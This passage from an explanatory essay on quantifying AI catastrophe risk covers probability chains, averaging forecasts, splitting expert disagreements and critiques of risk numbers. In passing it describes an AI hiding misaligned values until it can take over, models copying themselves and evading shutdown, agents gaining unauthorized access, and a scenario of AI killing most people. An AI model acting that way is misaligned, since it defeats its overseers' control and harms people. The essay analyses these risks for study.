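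Critics made the same point with coins. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability, and a player wins only if both land heads. Her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the average is 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, she would gain $5 per game on average, so she should play. The geometric mean of the odds gives her a chance of about 9%, and if she relied on it, she would turn down the bet.

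The geometric mean of the odds is suited to combining forecasts from several people who have each considered a question, and it has done well at this in large comparisons with the outcomes of real events. But pooling opinions is a different task from averaging over possible worlds, and the simulation generates its combinations of answers at random, so they don't represent anyone's considered opinion.

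The random mixing also removes the covariance between steps. Suppose one person gives 0.1 to every step and another gives 0.99. Their products are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, most of the resulting sets combine high and low answers, and the average product falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. In the real survey, keeping each person's six answers together raised the ordinary average from 9.65% to about 17.3%, although gaps in the answers may explain some of the difference. The author acknowledged that the method is fragile when the steps are linked, but found mostly weak correlations and thought the conclusion would survive. It survives as a claim about typical results, since the geometric mean of the odds was only 2.3% even with each person's answers kept together, but not as an estimate of the risk.

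The result also depends heavily on a few very low answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised it from 1.6% to about 7%.

The method had worked well on the problem it was designed for. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when the usual estimates suggest there should be many. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy got ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of no civilisations. The three researchers wanted to know the chance that there are none, so they needed the share of low results, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe is the average of the results.

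The spread of results is still useful. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and the owner then learns that a bad electrician wired some of the houses on her street. Those houses have a 50% chance of catching fire, and the rest have a 1% chance. Her overall risk is still 10% until she finds out who wired her house, but she now has a good reason to find out, because a house with a 50% risk needs new wiring and one with a 1% risk needs very little. The contest entry recommended much more research into whether the risk from AI is high or low. That advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure, but it does require the disagreement among respondents to reflect facts that someone could discover, such as who wired the house.

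### Carrying a whole distribution through the chain

An interactive version of Carlsmith's model, built with the modelling software Analytica, makes it easier to see what happens to the average. Users can enter their own probabilities for his six premises or choose those of the people who reviewed his report. The software fits a curve to the reviewers' answers for each premise, draws values from the six curves, and multiplies them to produce a distribution of the final risk instead of a single number. With the reviewers' answers, half of the distribution was below 1%, and a tenth was above 15%.

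The model's builders also started from Carlsmith's own 5% and gradually widened the uncertainty around each premise. The median result fell to about 0.75%, but the average fell only slightly. Greater uncertainty made most results smaller and a few much larger, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the average. The average fell at all only because the builders held each input's median fixed and let its average drift.

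They also pointed out that uncertainty has the opposite effect on the median risk if the chain lists steps to survival rather than steps to catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and the chance of each is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability and independently of the other. The four possible products are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, so the median risk is 9% and the average is 25%. If survival instead requires two things to go right, with the same chances, the median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk is 91% and the average risk is 75%. In both cases the average is the same as if each step had a chance of 0.5, but uncertainty lowers the median risk in the first case and raises it in the second. A forecaster who reports the median can therefore make the risk look low or high by the way she words the steps.

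Whether to treat catastrophe or survival as the long chain is a question about the world that more careful statistics can't settle. Soares thinks that many things must go right for humanity to survive, while others expect people to cope in ways nobody can list in advance. The Analytica model uses only Carlsmith's version of the chain, and it draws the six values independently, so it leaves out the covariance too. To include it, someone would have to estimate how strongly the premises are linked, or draw each reviewer's answers as a set.

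### Checking an estimate

Cora can check her total of 26% in less than an hour:

1. Before she multiplies anything, she writes down the total risk that seems right to her. If she writes 10%, either that figure or one of her inputs is wrong, and she should find out which instead of splitting the difference.
2. She converts the estimate to 1,000 futures. There are 250 with an explosion and a catastrophe, 250 with an explosion and no catastrophe, 10 with a catastrophe but no explosion, and 490 with neither. If any of these counts looks absurd, she changes the input behind it.
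3. She multiplies neighbouring steps in her chains and reads the result as a sentence. For loss of control, she gave 0.85 and 0.75 to the last two uncertain steps, which multiply to 0.64. So she is claiming that once it proves much harder to build safe systems than unsafe but attractive ones, humanity will probably lose power for good.
4. She estimates the chance of getting to the end of 2050 without an AI catastrophe, starting from what would have to go right. It should come to about 74%. If it comes to 50%, she has probably left out a way to fail in one calculation or a way to survive in the other.
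5. If she has pictured several kinds of world, she multiplies p by q within each one before averaging.
6. She moves one input at a time between the lowest and highest values she takes seriously. With q from 0.2 to 0.7, her total runs from 11% to 36%. With p from 0.3 to 0.7, it runs from about 16% to 36%, and with s from 0.01 to 0.05, only from 25.5% to 27.5%. She should work on q next and can leave s alone.

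## Finding where two parties disagree

Cora puts the explosion risk at 25% and Ada puts it at 8%. Once they have checked that they mean the same events and the same deadline, they can work out how much of the gap comes from p and how much from q, and so which of the two to argue about.

### Splitting the gap

Cora's risk is 3.125 times Ada's. Dividing each of her inputs by Ada's gives

25% ÷ 8% = (0.5 ÷ 0.8) × (0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 0.625 × 5 = 3.125

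Cora thinks an explosion is less likely than Ada does, but her q is five times as high as Ada's, so her estimate of the risk is higher.

The gap is also 17 percentage points, which are harder to split because the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Suppose they start from Ada's numbers and replace them with Cora's one at a time:

| | Due to p | Due to q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
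| Change p first | −3 | +20 | +17 |
| Change q first | −15 | +32 | +17 |
| Average | −9 | +26 | +17 |

Neither order is better, so it is fairest to average their results. Averaging gives a part due to p equal to the difference in p times the average of the two q's (−0.3 × 0.3), and a part due to q equal to the difference in q times the average of the two p's (0.4 × 0.65).

Ratios are easier to use when two estimates are orders of magnitude apart, because each input contributes one factor and the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Percentage points are better for decisions, because expected loss rises in proportion to probability. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% multiplies the risk by ten but adds only 0.09 points, while going from 20% to 40% doubles it and adds 20 points. Ratios can also mislead when risks are high. Estimates of 80% and 90% seem close, but they imply survival chances of 20% and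 10%, so the first is twice the second.

Ada and Ben both have an explosion risk of 8%, but they disagree about both p and q. Going from Ada's numbers to Ben's multiplies p by 0.125, which contributes −31.5 points to the change in risk, and multiplies q by 8, which contributes +31.5 points. Each of these disagreements is larger than the one between Ada and Cora over q, but they happen to cancel. Any important news would end the agreement. If an explosion began tomorrow, for example, Ada's risk would rise to 10% and Ben's to 80%.

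### Bostrom and Goertzel

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, split a disagreement between two well-known writers on the subject, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that combine to cause it. In their tree, a superintelligent AI causes a global catastrophe only if six things are all true, so the model multiplies six probabilities:

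- P1: such an AI is possible.
- P2: people create a "seed" AI, which then repeatedly improves itself.
- P3: containment fails, and the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
- P4: people fail to give it safe goals.
- P5: it fails to give itself safe goals.
- P6: no other agent, such as another AI, deters it from acting unsafely.

The first two roughly correspond to p and the other four to q.

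Bostrom and Goertzel differ on P3, P4 and P5. On P3, containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with the wrong values hides them until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks lies are hard to keep up, so an AI less clever than people would give itself away while they could still correct it or shut it down. On P4, Bostrom argues that it is far easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human values. Goertzel accepts that human values are harder to learn than most things, but doesn't think they are extraordinarily hard. On P5, Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants to. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on universal values, which could be closer to human ones, though he doesn't claim that people would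 like them.

Baum and colleagues chose numbers to represent these positions:

| | Bostrom | Goertzel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3, containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| P4, people fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| P5, it fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | 5.1 |

The largest factor comes from P4. P3 contributes little because spotting an AI's bad values early is only one part of containing it.

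Baum and colleagues set the other three probabilities to 1 for both men, so the whole gap between their totals comes from q. They admit they had no justification for this and think P2 should be well below 1. If both men put P2 at 0.5, their totals would fall to 26% and 5%. The ratio would still be 5.1, but the gap would shrink from 41 points to 21.

Baum and colleagues also made their own estimate by weighting the two positions on each question. They gave Goertzel's view a weight of 0.9 on containment and 0.7 on P4, but gave Bostrom's view a weight of 0.9 on P5. The result was 25%, compared with 26% when both views had equal weight on every question, so a reader couldn't tell from the totals alone how strongly they favored one view on these questions.

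They warn that both men could be wrong, that the estimates took little effort, and that some could be off by orders of magnitude. The right values also depend on how people design the AI and how hard they try to make it safe. The totals therefore deserve little weight, but the breakdown is useful because it helps explain a practical dispute. Bostrom has favoured keeping an AI project physically isolated, while Goertzel thinks an AI that mixes with people is less likely to go astray. Isolation should lower P3, but it might raise P4 by giving the AI less chance to learn human values. Bostrom already puts P4 at 0.9, so raising it could increase the total by at most a ninth, whereas Goertzel puts it at 0.4, so raising it could make the total up to two and a half times as high.

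### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 2022 medians for extinction from AI that Grace and colleagues cite come from this tournament. Its 169 participants discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them over four stages, and the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

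A summary that the institute wrote with Hadshar gives these medians:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Although the participants had good reason to persuade each other, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

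A survey after the tournament allows a rough breakdown of the gap. Among respondents, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, a ratio of 8.9. When asked to assume that AGI, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070, they gave medians of 1% and 6%. Assuming AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070, dividing each group's first median by its second implies a 22.5% chance of AGI by that date for superforecasters and 33% for experts. The ratio of 8.9 is therefore the product of a factor of about 1.5 for whether AGI arrives and a factor of 6 for whether extinction follows.

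This is only a rough guide, because medians from separate questions don't necessarily follow the product rule, and the conditional question covered extinction from any cause. The arrival of AGI is also not the same event as an intelligence explosion. But most of the disagreement seems to have been about how dangerous advanced AI would be rather than whether it would arrive.

### The adversarial collaboration

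In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether the two sides disagreed because they hadn't spent long enough on each other's arguments. It used an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report recruiting 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online, and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

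The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk as the reason. By the end, both groups could state each other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

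The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The researchers selected a few dozen of about 250 ideas for forecasting. They measured how much each answer would change a person's estimate on average, and how much it would change the gap between two people's estimates.

The best crux for closing the gap was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The researchers illustrate it with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael:

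| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would move them further apart, and a no would bring them closer. Using a compromise probability of about 22% for a yes, the expected gap is a little under 22 points, about 5% smaller than before. Nearly all of the expected convergence comes from Yael worrying less if nothing happens. Yael herself expects no convergence. Using her own 31.5% probability for a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because anyone who updates consistently must expect her estimate to stay the same on average.

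Other questions would have widened the gap, most of all whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while most sceptics would not change theirs at all. The sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried, so each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted.

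The short-range questions explained little of the disagreement. Different expectations about the more distant future seem to be among its main causes. Both groups expected very capable AI, but they disagreed about whether it would quickly transform the world. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic thought this would happen by 2450. The concerned group gave a 43% probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%.

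The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. Each figure is a median, so the columns may not add up to 100%.

| Bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

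Over the whole thousand years, the groups put the risk at similar levels, 30% and 40%, but this question has both broader outcomes and a later deadline. Broadening the outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from more than 100 to under 5, but widens the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the deadline then narrows the gap to 10 points. The sceptics mostly expected harm to come later and to leave survivors, and they still did not accept that AI was an urgent danger.

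*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) is the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The METR question remains open until the end of 2030. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is relevant because the agents gained unauthorized access, but a yes resolution also requires evidence that models can copy themselves and evade shutdown outside a test.

### Choosing a crux

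The crux that two parties test should bear on the input that causes the gap between their estimates. For Ada and Cora that input is q. Agreeing on p would widen their gap, because their difference over p currently offsets part of their difference over q. If Ada lowered her p to Cora's 0.5, her risk estimate would fall to 5% and the gap would grow from 17 points to 20. If Cora raised hers to Ada's 0.8, her risk estimate would rise to 40% and the gap would be 32 points.

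The answer also has to be uncertain enough for the question to be useful. In the collaboration, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but gave that only about a 0.25% chance. This is worth watching for as an alarm, but two people waiting for it would probably learn little by 2030.

Both parties need to know in advance how the answer to a question would change their views. In a study by Rosenberg and colleagues, ten participants said explosive economic growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others took it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come. People could argue for years about whether the growth will happen without addressing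 their disagreement about the risk.

Only some disagreements can be tested. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Observations can settle a factual premise and are evidence about a causal one. To resolve a definitional dispute, the parties need to agree on a definition. A moral dispute, such as how much the extinction of humanity would matter, doesn't belong in p or q.

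Finally, the two sides need a judge they both accept. One question in the collaboration asked whether someone would find a solution to the alignment problem in principle, as judged by a panel that the concerned team would choose. A yes would have lowered the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% and left the median sceptic's at 0.1%.

### A test agreed in advance

Ada and Cora decide to test whether safety methods keep working as AI becomes more capable. They give AI agents until the end of 2028 to develop a method for making a new model safe. Experts they both trust will then give that model hidden tasks in which it could take access nobody has granted it. If the model takes any such access, the method fails.

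They agree that failure has a 0.8 chance if an explosion would end in catastrophe and a 0.4 chance if it would not. Failure is therefore twice as likely in the first case, so by Bayes's rule it doubles the odds of catastrophe. A pass has chances of 0.2 and 0.6, so it divides the odds by three. Ada starts at odds of 1 to 9 and Cora at even odds. Assuming that the result has no bearing on p, they end up here:

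| | Before | Method fails | Method passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's q | 10% | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| Cora's q | 50% | 66.7% | 25% |
| Ada's explosion risk | 8% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| Cora's explosion risk | 25% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Gap in explosion risk, in points | 17 | 18.8 | 9.6 |

If the method passes, their estimates end up much closer in percentage points. If it fails, their estimates end up slightly further apart, even though both have moved in the same direction and neither person has made a mistake. In either case, Cora's odds of catastrophe remain nine times Ada's, because both multiply their odds by the same number.

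Repeating the test would eventually narrow the gap between their estimates, measured in percentage points. After four independent passes, Ada's q would be about 0.1% and Cora's 1.2%. After ten independent failures, both would be above 99%. Real tests are rarely independent, since a second model from the same laboratory may well share the first one's faults, so ten failures could provide little more evidence than one.

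Now suppose Ada writes down a 0.8 chance of failure whether or not an explosion would end in catastrophe, because she expects early methods to fail in any case and thinks developers will repair them in time. A failure would then leave her q at 10% and raise Cora's to 67%, widening the gap from 40 points to almost 57. The test would be a poor way to bring them together, but writing down their probabilities would have shown them a better crux before they spent any money on the test. They disagree about whether developers would fix the fault, so they should look for a question about repairs, such as whether a fault of this kind reappears in the next two generations of models.

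The two parties need to commit to these numbers beforehand because most results can be interpreted in more than one way. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants pictured different events when they read the same question. When asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine an AI defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine an event that only technically fits the wording.

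### Whether to split the difference

Disagreement can itself be evidence. If Ada considers Cora as well informed and careful as herself, then before they compared estimates she would have thought each of them equally likely to have made a mistake. Their disagreement gives her no reason to assume that the mistake is Cora's. On this view, Ada should move her estimate about halfway toward Cora's, and Cora should do the same.

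According to a theorem by Robert Aumann, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational people who start with identical probabilities must have the same current probabilities if those current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. But the article also notes that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful, and that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. The theorem also doesn't establish whether it is better to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, as the sceptics in the collaboration did, or from the fate of animals that met a more intelligent species, as the concerned group did.

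Averaging two people's estimates can also be wrong when they are equally reliable. Suppose two doctors both start at even odds that a patient has a disease, and then each runs a different, independent test. One result multiplies the odds of disease by four, which takes the first doctor to 80%. The other multiplies them by one and a half, which takes the second to 60%. If they share their results, they should multiply the two factors to get odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. Averaging would give 70%, which ignores that both results are evidence of disease.

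So Ada should first ask what Cora knows. Suppose both began at 10%, and Cora has since found evidence that is nine times as likely if an explosion would end in catastrophe than if it would not. Once Ada has seen the evidence and found it sound, she should move to 50%. If Ada has already seen the evidence and thinks it worthless, they disagree about its strength. They might then compromise by treating it as three times as likely, which is halfway between one and nine in ratio terms and gives a q of 25%.

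Someone who moves their estimate towards other people's also has to consider how those people formed theirs. Ten people who got their estimate from the same book are hardly better evidence than one. In the 2022 tournament, the top 20% of experts at predicting other participants' forecasts gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI, compared with 3% for all AI experts. That might be a reason to trust low estimates, but the group contained only five people, and people who are good at predicting others' forecasts aren't necessarily good at forecasting 2100. The two sides' track records don't show whom to follow either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on short-range questions.

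People sometimes keep their views even after a serious attempt to resolve a disagreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said there was no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many came away with a clearer idea of when each side's theory held.

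A compromise between two estimates depends on how they are averaged. The arithmetic mean of the collaboration's final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. The second method gives much more weight to the sceptics' very low figure, which would be too much if they had simply not thought about how they might be wrong.

The result also depends on which numbers Ada and Ben average. If they average their explosion risks, they stay at 8%, but if they average their inputs first, p and q both become 0.45 and the risk is 20%. The first method assumes that one of them is right about both inputs. The second treats p and q as separate questions, so it gives a quarter of the weight to the possibility that Ada is right about p and Ben about q, which would make the risk 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, eight times what either of them believes. If Ada is an expert on automated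 research and Ben is an expert on controlling AI, they should take that possibility very seriously.

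## Judging how much trust the numbers deserve

Comparing and averaging estimates is worthwhile only if they contain some information about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI contain very little.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic: past frequencies, theory and personal judgement.

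Insurers predict a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents, and choosing a different set of drivers, or reference class, might change the answer by 20%. For AI, the choice can change the answer more than a thousandfold. Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave extinction risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss comparisons with animal extinctions or deadly accidents, because neither is evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

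Theory can be used to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory or data for AI. Some estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

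This objection is stronger against q than against p. The feedback-loop model at least predicts how fast software should improve, and people can check that. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones if they are clearly defined and matter outside the test.

That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that those two groups differ by a factor of at least 100. They also read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

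A good track record doesn't necessarily show whose judgement to trust about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. F reports the true probability of every event. G also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. On the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. On the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, F would need about a trillion.

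Those numbers are so large because the imaginary test consists mostly of questions about fairly likely events. Suppose someone instead asked G about 300 independent events that she puts at 1%, and none of them happened. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so her floor would look doubtful. A test of rare events could therefore reveal an exaggeration of this size. But it could not show that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events carries over to AI, and this limitation is the stronger part of the argument.

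Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Besides the self-selection of AI researchers, they point out that people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the higher end of her range. But that incentive need not distort her answer. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.02% or 2%, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%, which is also the right figure to use in a decision.

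They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. They think a government that bans the open release of AI models must be able to justify the ban to the people who lose the benefits, and that an unexplained estimate of 10% doesn't do that. They don't object to companies or academics using such numbers.

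More than two years later they republished the essay in their newsletter as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new preface. They write that the estimates are no more rigorous than in 2024, although politicians and the public now give them far more attention. They object that policymakers may assume these probabilities come from a validated method, as most other quantitative forecasts do. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

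### What a decision implies

Defenders of forecasting reply that nobody can avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. Suppose the coastal town can pay €5 million for a wall that would certainly prevent a €50 million breach this winter. If it refuses, it is acting as if the chance of a breach were below 10%. A government that does nothing about AI is likewise acting as if the risk were too low to justify action.

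This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that declining to give a number is neutral. But the refusal only shows that the town's implied probability is below 10%. If the town would have paid €1 million for the same wall, its implied probability is also above 2%. More decisions at different prices would narrow the range, but one or two aren't enough to establish a figure like 6%. The inference also assumes that the town cares only about expected loss. If it refused because the builders would have had to evict people, the refusal reveals little about how likely it thinks the storm is.

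So the reply supports a range more often than a precise number. Cora's total risk ran from 11% to 36% as she varied q between 0.2 and 0.7. She can support a safety measure that is worthwhile at any risk above 5% without settling on a value for q. But if the measure is worthwhile only above 30%, her decision depends on her choice of q, which she can't defend.

The uncertainty also counts against confident claims on the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter suggested that policies should also help if it is high. That seems right, and it offers a way to act on a range of probabilities.

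### Very small probabilities

Some people avoid the problem by calling the risk practically zero. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticised this in *On Overconfidence*, a 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Readers had complained about an online risk calculator whose lowest option for dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01%, and some wanted to enter one in a million.

Alexander thinks they were claiming far more knowledge than they had. In the experiments he cites, people who said they were 99% sure of an answer to a true-or-false question were wrong about 20% of the time. People who claimed a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong about 5% of the time, 50,000 times as often as they claimed. He also suggests imagining a million predictions about technology in the next century, each as hard as the one about AI. At 25 to a page, they would fill about 27 books the length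 of *War and Peace*. Someone entitled to one-in-a-million confidence should expect only one mistake in all those books.

A very small probability also has to account for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Alexander mentions a group of investment bankers whose model gave their trading strategy a 1 in 10¹³⁵ chance of missing its targets in a given year. The strategy missed them the next year, in the financial crisis.

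The historian Richard Carrier put the risk far below one in a million when a contributor to the forum LessWrong interviewed experts about AI by email. In *All existential risks are of such vastly low probability*, Carrier distinguished two kinds of badly made AI. The first has more power than its makers intended and causes trouble, but people soon get it under control. The second is powerful enough to stop people from taking its power away. He put the chance that the first would cause human extinction against people's will at less than 1 in 10²⁰. He gave the second a 33% to 67% chance of doing so if it existed, but put the chance that it would ever exist at less than 1 in 10²⁰.

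A commenter noticed that the first figure is partly a matter of definition, since Carrier had described that kind of AI as one that humans overcome. The second figure is the real prediction. Carrier argued that AI depends on power stations and servers that people can shut down or bomb, and that any attempt by the AI to build its own would be too obvious to succeed. This is a sensible reason to lower q, but it can't justify a probability that small. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that his reasoning is mistaken, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that such an AI comes to exist in that case, the probability is at least one in a billion, which is a hundred billion times his limit. On Alexander's shelf, 10²⁰ predictions would come to more than 300,000 copies of *War and Peace* for every person alive.

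Carrier was not sceptical about AI itself. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 if no disaster intervened. He also gave a human-level AI built at the time of the interview at least a 33% chance of making itself massively superhuman within five years if someone funded the work.

A more recent example is Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with the podcast host Prakash Narayanan (not the computer scientist). Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". A probability of exactly zero is even harder to defend than Carrier's estimate, because no evidence can change it. Updating on evidence multiplies the odds, and multiplying odds of 0 still gives 0.

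### Strange claims and small targets

Nielsen's commenters objected that if people may not give a catastrophe a probability of one in a million, they must also give a substantial probability to every strange claim they can't disprove, such as that there is a teacup in space. They are right that a minimum of 1% can't apply to everything, because at most 100 mutually exclusive claims can have a probability of 1% each, and anyone can invent more than that.

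A forecaster can arrive at a large probability just because she doesn't know how large a risk is. Suppose she spreads her credence evenly over the twenty powers of ten between 1 in 10²⁰ and 1. Her average is about 2%, and 90% of that comes from the range between 0.1 and 1. If she spreads it over a hundred powers of ten instead, the average falls to about 0.4%. She has no evidence about the risk in either case, and her figure depends on how many tiny possibilities she chose to include.

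Alexander agrees that very small probabilities are sometimes justified. Anyone can say that a particular person will not win the lottery, because only one of millions of tickets wins. He compares this to throwing darts at a board that is almost entirely red. A player needs no skill to be confident of hitting red, but would need a great deal to be equally confident if only half the board were red.

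The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how much the claim includes. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, an AI spreads biological weapons through major cities and then triggers them with a chemical spray in mid-2030, killing most people. Pinker quotes this passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) as an example of the forecasts he doubts. A reader could reasonably give that exact sequence a tiny probability because it contains so many details. But q covers every way an explosion could end in extinction or permanent loss of control, so doubts about the chemical spray barely lower it.

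Unlike the teacup, the broader claim also has some positive evidence. AI systems have already gained access that nobody gave them, and many people who know the technology well take the danger seriously. None of this establishes a q of 0.5, or even 0.1, but it does make 1 in 10²⁰ indefensible. Alexander's argument is good at ruling out absurdly low numbers but gives little help in choosing between 0.1% and 10%. A forecaster needs arguments about AI to make that choice, and the objectors are right to demand them.

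### Forecasts that people can check

The 2022 tournament provides one test of forecasters' judgement. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, those 38 covered AI benchmarks and other signs of progress in AI, along with subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

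Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but they may have differed on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to AI developments that later happened, while experts had assigned 24.6%. Both groups seem to have underestimated these developments, the superforecasters by more.

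These averages cover only the developments that happened, so a forecaster who said 100% to everything would have looked perfect. If, to simplify, each group had given its average figure to every AI question, the experts would have been more accurate on the Brier score only if more than about 17% of the events happened, since 17% is midway between the two figures.

One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether good short-term forecasters have different views about long-term risk. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, since they were equally accurate but far apart on extinction from AI. They disagreed mostly about how dangerous advanced AI would be and less about whether it would arrive, but the AI questions tested only the second issue. A record of underestimating AI progress is a reason to raise a low p, but it is much weaker evidence about q.

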